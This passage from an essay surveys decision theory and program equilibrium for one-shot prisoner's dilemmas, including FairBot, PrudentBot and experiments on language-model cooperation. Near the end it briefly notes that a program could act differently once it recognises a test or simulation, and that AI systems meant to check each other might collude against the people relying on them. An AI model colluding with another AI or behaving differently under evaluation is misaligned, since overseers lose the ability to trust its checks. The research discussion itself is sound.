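Soares also thinks that when people are torn about such problems, their decisions depend more on personal factors, such as their personalities and whatever arguments they have just heard. This makes it harder for humans to rely on correlation. If they decide because of a public outcry over the patients or one persuasive speech, there may be nothing corresponding to that influence in the maximiser's reasoning. They would have better grounds for expecting the maximiser to choose as they do if they decided by a calculation that it might also make.

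Matching choices alone don't justify cooperating. Suppose someone built the maximiser to cooperate in every game. Humans who decide to cooperate after careful thought will match it, but it would have cooperated whatever they chose. The choices are therefore independent, and the humans would save another billion people by defecting. However, two procedures can differ in detail and still give dependent answers, as when one pupil uses long division and another uses repeated subtraction.

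Under EDT, any source of dependence between the two choices can justify cooperating, provided that s is high enough. FDT requires both choices to depend on the same function, and it is not always clear when two machines compute the same function. Neither theory requires the partner to be another instance of oneself. Some language models seem not to require this either. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, found that these models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated self.

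Two agents can face a symmetric game without sharing values. In an online discussion of timeless decision theory, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that symmetry in this case requires the game to stay the same when the agents swap places both in the game and in each other's utility functions. Swapping humans with the paperclip maximiser but leaving the payoffs alone would produce humans who want paperclips. If lives and paperclips are swapped too, the problem is the same as before.

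The shared procedure is like a function with two inputs, the agent's own payoffs and its partner's. Humans enter the payoffs in lives first and those in paperclips second, and the maximiser does the reverse. If the function uses only the numbers, both agents enter 3, 2, 1 and 0 for each input and must get the same output. Different values therefore don't by themselves weaken the evidence that the partner will make the same choice.

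Unrelated values can weaken the correlation indirectly. Some decision procedures depend on what the payoffs stand for. Humans who would cooperate over money but refuse to gamble with lives are not deciding from the numbers alone, and the paperclip maximiser may have no similar exception for paperclips. The gaps between payoffs may also differ. Suppose the humans' payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the maximiser's are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both follow evidential decision theory (EDT). If each expects their choices to match with probability 0.73, the maximiser should cooperate, because its threshold is 5/7 (about 0.71), but the humans should defect, because theirs is 0.75. The same reasoning would then produce different choices, so neither side should have been so confident of a match.

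Unusual values are also evidence of an unusual origin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) mentions two ways for agents to become similar. They may share a source, as when two AI systems use the same base model or two animals share genes, or they may separately reach similar solutions to similar tasks. A maximiser from another dimension shares no source with humans, so only convergence could make it reason as they do. It might well have converged on arithmetic and probability, since anything that makes a lot of paperclips needs both. It is less clear that it would converge on the same decision theory, because a maximiser could do very well on ordinary problems with either CDT or EDT.

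Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent which initially gives simpler universes higher probability will expect some relation between its behaviour and its surroundings, which may include other agents. A universe whose agents work in similar ways takes less information to describe, so the agent considers it more probable. The agent therefore has some reason to expect similarity even with an alien partner, but the proof shows only that the relation is positive, while cooperation in the running game requires an s above 1/2.

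### Equilibria for players who expect to choose alike

In standard game theory, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The running game's only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a random device chooses an outcome and tells each player their part in it. This doesn't support cooperation here, because a player told to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting, whatever the partner was told. The device correlates the players' instructions, while the symmetry argument relies on what a player learns from their own decision.

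Spohn's dependency equilibrium allows the players' choices to be correlated. It is a probability distribution over the four outcomes, which determines how likely the partner is to cooperate given each of the player's acts. Each act's expected payoff is calculated on the assumption that the player chooses it, and the distribution is an equilibrium if, for each player, no act has a higher expected payoff than those the player might choose. Players therefore maximise the same conditional expectations as a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT).

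If each player has some chance of cooperating and some chance of defecting, the two acts must have the same conditional payoff, so s must be 1/2. Spohn finds a family of such equilibria in a game with the same payoffs. If each player cooperates with probability x, the partner cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 when the player cooperates and x/2 when the player defects, and both acts have a conditional payoff of 1 + x. For example, when x is 1/2, the two probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and each player's expected payoff is 1.5.

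Mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium. If both players are certain to cooperate, probabilities conditional on defection are undefined, so Spohn considers distributions that give every outcome a positive probability and lets them approach certain cooperation. Suppose that in the rare cases where one player defects, the other nearly always does too. Defecting is then worth about 1 and cooperating about 2, however rare defection becomes.

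Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one. (According to *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025), this is no longer true under a stricter definition of the limiting cases.) Some lopsided arrangements are dependency equilibria too. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely: both players cooperate, both defect, or Bob cooperates and Ann defects. Ann expects 2 whichever act she chooses and Bob expects 1 whichever he chooses, so Bob does no better than under mutual defection.

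*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends dependency equilibrium to players who are uncertain about each other's values, to study cooperation across a large universe. It proves that any improvement on a Nash equilibrium that leaves nobody worse off is a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation is therefore consistent with maximising conditional payoffs, but there are so many equilibria that players still need some other reason to expect a particular one.

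The economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium is more selective. In its simplest form, each player of a symmetric game chooses the strategy they would want everybody to use. In the running game, if everybody cooperates with probability q, each player expects 1 + q, so the only such equilibrium is certain cooperation, as with superrational players. Samoylenko's *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts this standard with the Nash-like behaviour that most research on AI agents studies. Roemer's players don't have to believe that their choices are correlated. If only one of them reasons this way, that player gets 0, so a selfish player needs some assurance that the partner is Kantian too.

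Fourny (2017) connects Hofstadter's idea to work by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass on players who believe that changing their own strategy might change their partner's. He proves that superrational choices in symmetric games meet two of Halpern and Pass's conditions. One is individual rationality, which requires that players get at least as much as they could guarantee themselves. Mutual cooperation meets this condition because each player gets 2 and could guarantee only 1.

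*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) represents the similarity between two players by a single number, b. When a player considers changing strategy, b is the probability that the partner makes the same change; otherwise the partner's strategy stays the same. A shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if neither player expects to gain by changing it. If both players are defecting, one who switches to cooperating expects a payoff of 2b instead of 1. If both are cooperating, one who switches to defecting expects b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b, instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/2.

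In both calculations, b equals s, which is easy to confuse with p, the probability that the choices will match. If a 60% similarity score means that the partner has a 60% chance of switching along with the player, s is 0.6 and the player should cooperate. If it means that the partner has a 60% chance of matching whichever choice the player makes, s is 0.2 and the player should defect. People who report such scores to players, as Kundu and colleagues did in experiments with language models, need to say which they mean.

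At b = 0, a similarity equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. At b = 1, it is the shared strategy that gives everyone the highest payoff, as in Roemer's theory. For values of b in between, there may be no equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues give as an example a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1 to each player. If both play rock, a player who switches to paper expects 2 − b, which is more than 1 unless the partner is certain to switch too. If both randomise, each expects less than 1 and can do better by settling on one move, because the partner may then choose the same move, which gives both players 1.

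Their definition also requires a symmetric game. Humans and a paperclip maximiser meet that requirement if both sides' payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, since the units don't matter, but not if the maximiser's payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Spohn's definition covers such cases because it doesn't assume that one player's change of strategy has an exact counterpart for the other.

Meulemans and colleagues go further toward explaining where the dependence between agents' choices comes from. Most models of learning agents treat an agent's own policy as separate from the world it is learning about. An embedded agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, so evidence about itself can be evidence about others. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given the true similarities between the agents, while in a subjective embedded equilibrium it is best given what the agent believes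 about those similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents who play repeatedly come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their initial beliefs gave some probability to the truth.

A follow-up paper, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), uses embedded equilibria to explain why AI agents cooperate in simple social dilemmas. The proof about repeated play is little help for agents that meet only once, because they have no shared history from which to learn how similar they are, so each must rely on its initial beliefs. Even in a long series of games, an agent that always cooperates may never learn whether its partner would also have defected if it had defected.

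### The causal theorist's reply

Causal theorists such as Lewis still defect however large s is, because they think s measures only what the player would learn from cooperating. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal theorist who regards similarity as mere correlation will reject their equilibrium as a guide to rational choice. They offer it mainly as a description of how language models behave.

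Carlsmith objects that followers of CDT work with payoffs they shouldn't expect. Suppose a player is 99% sure that an exact copy will defect. On the causal calculation, cooperating is worth 0.02 and defecting 1.02. But if the player did cooperate, the copy would too, and the player would get 2. A causal theorist can agree that a cooperator should expect 2. They use the 0.02 only to compare the two options with the copy's choice held fixed, and defecting yields 1 more whatever that choice is.

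Leslie argues that even a causal theorist should distrust this column-by-column comparison of the four outcomes. Suppose the partner is an actor who watches the player and tries to imitate them, but occasionally fails. Defecting still gives the player a better result in each column, yet it would be foolish, because the player's choice largely determines which column they end up in. Leslie thinks an accurate replica guarantees a match just as well as an imitator does. He calls the relation between the player's choice and the replica's "quasi-causation" and says it is equally good for getting things done. The causal theorist agrees about the actor, because the player causes the actor's choice, but thinks the word "quasi" hides the difference in dispute.

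Another objection is that, even under EDT, correlated choices may not justify cooperation when players know their own temperaments. Suppose that half of all people have a cooperative temperament and half don't, that partners always have the same temperament, and that each person acts in keeping with it 90% of the time. A player who doesn't know their own temperament should expect the partner to cooperate with probability 0.82 if the player cooperates and 0.18 if the player defects, so s is 0.64, which is enough for cooperation. But people often know their own temperaments. A player who knows that they are cooperative should expect the partner to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the player does, so s is zero and EDT recommends defecting.

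Correlation that comes from a shared background disappears once players know enough about themselves. The kind Hofstadter describes is harder to remove because it comes from a shared calculation. Two players can know everything about their own inclinations and still not know the result of that calculation, just as a pupil dividing 507 by 13 doesn't know what she or the other pupils will get until she has done the sum. This is a good reason to look for a shared procedure and not just a shared background, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks that only causal effects should count.

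Spohn hopes to satisfy the causal theorist as well. He suggests that a common cause might "entangle" two players' decision situations, so their acts are correlated though neither affects the other. The players are free to maintain the entanglement and so justify cooperating, or to break it and defect. He admits that he has only outlined this defence. A causal theorist will ask why anyone would maintain the entanglement, since a player who breaks it while the partner maintains it gets 3. Spohn could answer that a player who breaks it should expect the partner to have broken it too, but that again treats one's own choice as evidence of the partner's.

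## Cooperating because each can read the other's program

When players' choices are merely correlated, neither observes the other, so a causal theorist can argue that cooperating has no effect on the partner. That argument fails if the partner reads the player's decision procedure and acts on what it finds. In the usual model, two owners each submit a computer program without knowing what the other has submitted. Each program then receives the other's source code and outputs either "cooperate" or "defect". The programs play the running game once, and the owners get the payoffs.

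A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner could get more by changing only their own program. Filan (2026) discusses the idea with Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP. Oesterheld points out that delegating the choice to programs that can't read each other makes no difference, because each owner would still do best to submit one that always defects. He thinks the model could apply quite literally to a charity that publishes the code it uses to divide its money, and more loosely to governments, which can read each other's constitutions and laws.

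### Programs that cooperate only with copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own. If they are identical it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984 and J. V. Howard another in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium", rediscovered the idea in 2004. (The program doesn't need to receive its own text as input, because programmers know how to write code that reproduces itself.)

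If both owners submit this program, each gets 2. An owner who submits anything else faces a partner that defects, so that owner gets at most 1. Neither can gain by deviating. Cooperation here doesn't require the owners to care about each other or believe anything about how the other thinks.

Both owners have to submit exactly the same text. Owners who can talk beforehand may agree on one, but strangers are unlikely to hit on it. Two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one says "if the texts match, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other says "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the program CliqueBot and compare a world full of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Humans and a paperclip maximiser from another dimension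 would almost certainly be in different cliques.

An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the owners would then have to anticipate each other's programs. Looser tests of a program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code, and he thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

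Comparing texts can also support too many outcomes. Suppose two programs each defect unless the other's text is exactly as expected. When both texts match, the first program cooperates and the second cooperates 60% of the time. In the running game, the first program's owner gets 1.2 on average and the second's gets 2.4. Deviating would leave either owner with at most 1, so this is also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves, which is 1 in the running game.

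### FairBot

A better program would respond to what the partner's program does, however its code is written. The obvious method is to run the partner's program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program cooperates with it, instead of running that program. If FairBot finds a proof, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can prove facts about what programs do because programs can be encoded as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so Barasz and colleagues call FairBot unexploitable.

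Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is less obvious because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like the regress that the simulating programs ran into. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the FairBots' rules, as they do for two perfect predictors who cooperate conditionally.

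Löb's theorem concerns what a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. For any statement S, if the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. A consistent system therefore can't prove that conditional for every statement, because it could then prove that 0 = 1. This is surprising because proofs are supposed to establish truths.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove L and also check that L is provable, so it can prove S. By the theorem's assumption, S is then true. So if L is provable, S is true, and this is the statement L. The system can carry out this argument itself, so L is provable, and therefore S is too.

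Now suppose that humans and a paperclip maximiser have each written a FairBot, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the humans' program cooperates with the maximiser's, and B the statement that the maximiser's program cooperates with the humans'. The argument runs:

1. If B is provable, A is true, because the humans' program cooperates when it finds a proof of B.
2. If A is provable, B is true, because the maximiser's program cooperates when it finds a proof of A.
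3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

The first two lines follow from the two programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove them. Each program therefore finds the proof it searches for, and both cooperate. The programs' code doesn't have to be similar for this argument to work. Barasz and colleagues add that the programs needn't even use the same axioms, provided that both sets of axioms can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument.

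Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because each searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and defects only if it finds none. The logic doesn't depend on which act is better for anyone. The same proof with the two acts exchanged applies to a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner defects. Two such programs defect against each other, even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this program CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and calls FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

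Earlier work left open what happens when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for one formal system in which the two acts play symmetrical roles. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other, so the two must choose opposite acts. Because DUPOC can't be exploited, it must be the one that defects. It gets 3, and CUPOD gets 0.

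### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests, as does another PrudentBot.

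The test about DefectBot needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot takes consistency as an extra axiom when it checks how the other program treats DefectBot.

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program because the opponent's treatment of PrudentBot isn't enough to tell FairBot from CooperateBot. If FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, it provably does so, and CooperateBot provably cooperates too. Barasz and colleagues prove that any program of this kind whose choice depends only on how its opponent treats it must cooperate with CooperateBot if it cooperates with FairBot.

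Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against a program that cooperates with everyone, which may seem harsh, with the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost never does. Formally, this makes the virus an unconditional cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma, yet nobody feels obliged to spread it in return.

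Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is wise when somebody has submitted it on purpose. Its owner might have chosen at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates with whoever cooperates with CooperateBot, a third that cooperates with whoever cooperates with the second, and so on. An opponent that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. This argument seems right for a partner known to be a strategist, but it doesn't apply to the virus.

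### Lives and paperclips

The table gives the payoffs in the running game to the owner of the program on the left:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the humans submit PrudentBot and the maximiser submits FairBot. Both programs cooperate, which saves two billion people and makes two paperclips. The humans can't do better with any other program, including one that isn't in the table. To save three billion, they would need a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, but FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If FairBot defects, the humans can save at most one billion. The maximiser can't get more than two paperclips by switching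 programs either, because PrudentBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Neither program contains any information about lives or paperclips. Values matter only when an owner ranks the possible outcomes and picks a program. The humans compare two billion survivors with one billion, and the maximiser compares two paperclips with one, so neither needs an exchange rate between lives and paperclips. The sizes of the gaps between payoffs don't matter either. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for one side and 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the other, each owner still gets more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and neither can exploit the other. Cooperation that relies on correlated choices is more fragile, because the strength of the correlation it needs changes with the payoffs.

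An owner doesn't have to trust the partner either. Let t be the probability that the partner has submitted FairBot or PrudentBot, and suppose it has otherwise submitted DefectBot. Submitting PrudentBot is then worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t, whereas submitting DefectBot is worth 1. A perfect check of the partner's sincerity is also worth 1 + t, before subtracting for the resources it uses. If running PrudentBot uses almost no resources, even a small chance that the partner has submitted a conditional cooperator is enough to justify submitting it.

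However, no program is best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. For example, PrudentBot would do worse than DefectBot against an opponent designed to reward DefectBot and punish PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of an optimal program that would exclude these opponents.

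### Limits on proof

FairBot as described isn't quite a program, because no procedure can determine in general whether a statement has a proof. A usable version has to stop searching at some point. Critch and colleagues study programs that check every possible proof up to a length of k characters. The limit can change the outcome. A CUPOD that searches only ten characters cooperates with DefectBot, because proving that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

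Critch had already proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and it implies that two DUPOCs cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. But checking every string of even a few hundred characters would take impractically long. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for programs that search for proofs more efficiently.

PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way because it has to prove that another program's search fails, and such a proof may be longer than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues studied a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both of its tests. It cooperates with a copy of itself and with DUPOC if the necessary proofs fit within the limit, and defects against both if they don't. Whether they fit depends on an open problem about the length of consistency proofs.

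People can also misjudge how such programs will behave. Critch and colleagues stated that a program which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect" would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues, who had a computer check their proofs, found that the program defects against every program if the limit on its proof search is high enough. A proof that it will defect also proves the conditional, because "I cooperate" is then false, so the program can defect without learning anything about its partner. Critch and colleagues say that it makes little sense to treat owners as being in equilibrium when they can't foresee the outcome of a single game. Owners would be wise to choose a pair of programs whose behaviour someone has already proved.

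### Simulating the partner

Proofs also require code that one can reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests writing agents' strategies as ordinary code and having language models interpret it. This worked on several coordination games and a foraging task, but a language model can misinterpret the code, so the method can't offer FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

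A program can also run its partner's program if something stops the regress. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the partner's program would play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright. The others copy that choice in turn, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move, except that here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

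How small must ε be? In the running game, suppose a partner cooperates with probability q. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the partner's expected payoff is:

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If ε is below 1/2, this rises with q, so the partner does best by cooperating with certainty, which gets it 2. With ε at 0.1, a partner that always defects gets only 1.2. The condition is the same as under EDT for correlated choices, that s must be above 1/2. Here s is 1 − ε, because a partner that cooperates meets cooperation with probability 1 and one that defects meets it with probability ε. But a causal theorist can accept the dependence in this case, because it comes from one program running the other.

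A smaller ε gives better protection against defectors but takes longer. Against DefectBot, the simulating program gets 1 − ε on average, so DefectBot can exploit it slightly. Two simulating programs each need about 1/ε − 1 nested simulations on average, or 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01. Like FairBot, they cooperate with CooperateBot. With three or more players, each simulation can start several others, so the total may never stop growing. Cooper and colleagues solve that problem by having each program simulate the others at progressively earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game. If all the programs can see the same random numbers, this method can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, it can't support all the payoffs that comparing texts can.

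Strangers might well choose different designs, so it matters whether the designs work together. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another. They also cooperate with a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner will too". For example, the simulating program either cooperates outright or copies its partner, so it cooperates whenever its partner does. The proof-seeking program can prove this from the code, so it cooperates, and the simulating program does too.

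PrudentBot needs a small change for this to work. The simulating program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so a strict PrudentBot would reject it. Oesterheld's version accepts programs that defect against DefectBot with at least a set probability, which must be no higher than 1 − ε. CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself, so it doesn't cooperate with any of the other designs. The humans and the maximiser therefore don't have to agree on a program in advance, as long as neither submits a program like CliqueBot and each can read or run the other's program.

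### Defection and partial transparency

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If both owners submit DefectBot, neither can gain by switching, because DefectBot defects whatever program it reads. But an owner who switches to PrudentBot loses nothing, and gains if the other owner switches too. Unlike players of the ordinary game, owners who consider this possibility have a reason to leave the equilibrium.

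It is less clear whether cooperation would last in a large population of programs. A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement of the FairBot results argued that it would eventually collapse. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots do just as well as FairBots, so they could spread by chance until DefectBots could exploit them. The commenter argued that starting with PrudentBots wouldn't help, because FairBots could spread among them in the same way. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds became more common, and every population ended up cooperating fully. But the simulations started from random mixtures and didn't include the random drift that the objection relies on, so they don't refute it.

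Duclaux and colleagues also ask what happens when programs can't see each other's full code. Suppose each owner can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the partner but defects. The partner then can't make its cooperation depend on what the program really does, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs doesn't prevent this if the program can tell the tests from the real game. Simulating it has the same weakness, since a program that recognised the simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

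Duclaux and colleagues find that full cooperation becomes possible at a sharp threshold between zero and full transparency. Each program is given a probability for each program its partner might be, and cooperates if the total probability of partners it would cooperate with is high enough. The experiments use payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. When programs require a probability of 0.8, full cooperation is impossible if they can eliminate 47% of their uncertainty about the partner's identity, but possible at 48%. At a required probability of 0.5, eliminating 14% is enough, or 7% if programs judge similarity from the code instead of from behaviour. Programs that require certainty need full transparency. These figures depend on the eight programs and on how the experimenters blurred the information, but two agents may not need to understand each other completely to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues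 see this as a danger as well as an opportunity, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might cooperate against the people relying on them.

### Whether it is still the prisoner's dilemma

One can object that none of this answers the original question, because the owners choose programs, not whether to cooperate or defect. In that game defecting no longer dominates, since against FairBot, DefectBot gets 1 and another FairBot gets 2. Critch and colleagues openly describe a game between designers, built on top of the original one. As early as 1987, Binmore considered players who exchange descriptions of their programs, but he still rejected cooperation in the dilemma as irrational.

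The objection is correct about the owners' game, but as in the original dilemma, the programs play once, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and neither owner cares about the other's payoff. The new game adds inspection and commitment, and both are needed. An owner who could replace the program after the partner had read it would switch to DefectBot and get 3, and programs that can't read each other may as well always defect. With both, the partner has a reason to reciprocate that an ordinary player lacks, because if its code showed a plan to exploit the player, the player wouldn't cooperate.

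Program equilibrium shows that agents with unrelated values can cooperate in a single round if they can reveal and fix how they will choose. It doesn't show that two people in separate cells should cooperate. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the model. Whether humans could ever check an alien program well enough is a separate question.

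An owner who follows CDT can accept the argument for submitting PrudentBot. CDT holds the partner's program fixed, but that program's output still depends on the code the owner submits. Submitting PrudentBot causes a FairBot to cooperate, and submitting DefectBot causes it to defect. The calculation that gave 1 + t for PrudentBot and 1 for DefectBot uses only these causal effects, so followers of CDT and EDT can agree on it.

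A maximiser may instead submit its own mind as the program. If it follows CDT, it will defect once the partner has read its code, just as it would take both boxes after the forecast. A FairBot that can prove this will defect too, and the maximiser will get one paperclip. To get two, it has to hand the decision to a FairBot before the partner reads anything. A maximiser that follows FDT can get two without handing over the decision, because it treats its choice as determining what the partner can prove about it.

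## Readable dispositions, and the case that sympathy is what makes cooperation possible

Two programs can cooperate when each can read all of the other's code. People can't read each other that well, but they reveal something of themselves when they hesitate or blush. If a partner can sometimes tell what sort of player they are facing, being disposed to cooperate may benefit even someone who cares nothing about the partner.

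In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea. He was answering the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes who thinks it rational to make agreements but sees no reason to keep one when he would gain more by breaking it. Moore calls Gauthier's agents "non-tuist", meaning that they take no interest in the interests of the people they deal with. Gauthier distinguishes straightforward maximisers, who always choose whatever is best for themselves, from constrained maximisers, who pass up the gain from cheating as long as they expect their partner to do the same.

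Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* describes a constrained maximiser as acting on a joint strategy, a plan with a part for each player. When the players can't talk, this is the plan they would have agreed on if they could have signed binding contracts. In the running game, that plan is mutual cooperation. Sugden sees this as a kind of team reasoning, in which each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Most theories of team reasoning give the team a common objective, but Gauthier's players don't need one, because each agrees to the plan for their own payoff. Humans and a paperclip maximiser could reason this way.

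A constrained maximiser differs from a follower of EDT when the player has already seen the partner cooperate. The constrained maximiser still cooperates, but EDT recommends defecting, for 3 instead of 2, because the choice is no longer evidence about what the partner will do.

Binmore and others have objected that this makes no sense, since if a player takes 2 when 3 is available, the payoffs may have been wrong. Sugden avoids the problem by treating payoffs as a record of what a player would choose in decisions that involve nobody else. A maximiser could then take three paperclips over two when choosing alone, and still settle for two in a game with a partner. Sugden thinks this definition should leave open whether settling for two is rational, and it does.

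### How readable the players must be

Let r be the share of players who are constrained maximisers. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In all other cases both players defect and get 1.

Compared with that, a constrained maximiser gains 1 when it recognises another and loses 1 when a defector fools it, so it expects:

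1 + rp − (1 − r)q

A straightforward maximiser gains 2 whenever it fools a constrained one, and never loses, so it expects:

1 + 2rq

The constrained maximiser does better if rp is more than (1 + r)q. Dividing both sides by rq gives Gauthier's condition for this game:

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the players are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only when p is more than three times q. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, for example, a constrained maximiser expects 1.35 and a straightforward one 1.2. If q rises to 0.4, the constrained maximiser expects 1.25 and the straightforward one 1.4.

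| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must be more than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2 |

Gauthier assumes that two constrained maximisers either recognise each other or both defect. In the running game, the condition is the same even if one sometimes recognises the other without being recognised, with p as the chance that each recognises the other. This is because cooperating always lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2.

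These requirements can be easier to meet than the requirement for correlated choices, that the dependence s be above 1/2. If everyone is a constrained maximiser, p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, then a constrained maximiser expects 1.3 and a cheat among them expects 1.2, even though p and q differ by only 0.2. Constrained maximisers need less because they defect, and so risk nothing, unless they think they have recognised one another.

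With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, the disposition is advantageous only if r is above 2/7, or about 29%. Gauthier accepts that it would not be advantageous in a world of Fooles. Sugden points out that Gauthier didn't prove that constrained maximisation is always better, and that he relied on informal guesses about how readable people are and how many of them are already disposed to cooperate.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument works only for one person who joins a population of rule-followers. If two rational agents choose their dispositions when they face each other, r is no longer a fixed share of a population. With the same p and q, two constrained maximisers expect 1.9 each and two straightforward ones expect 1 each. If the dispositions differ, the constrained maximiser expects 0.8 and the straightforward one expects 1.4. An agent in either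 matching pair would do worse by switching alone, so choosing a disposition is a coordination problem. Franssen concludes that both agents would choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

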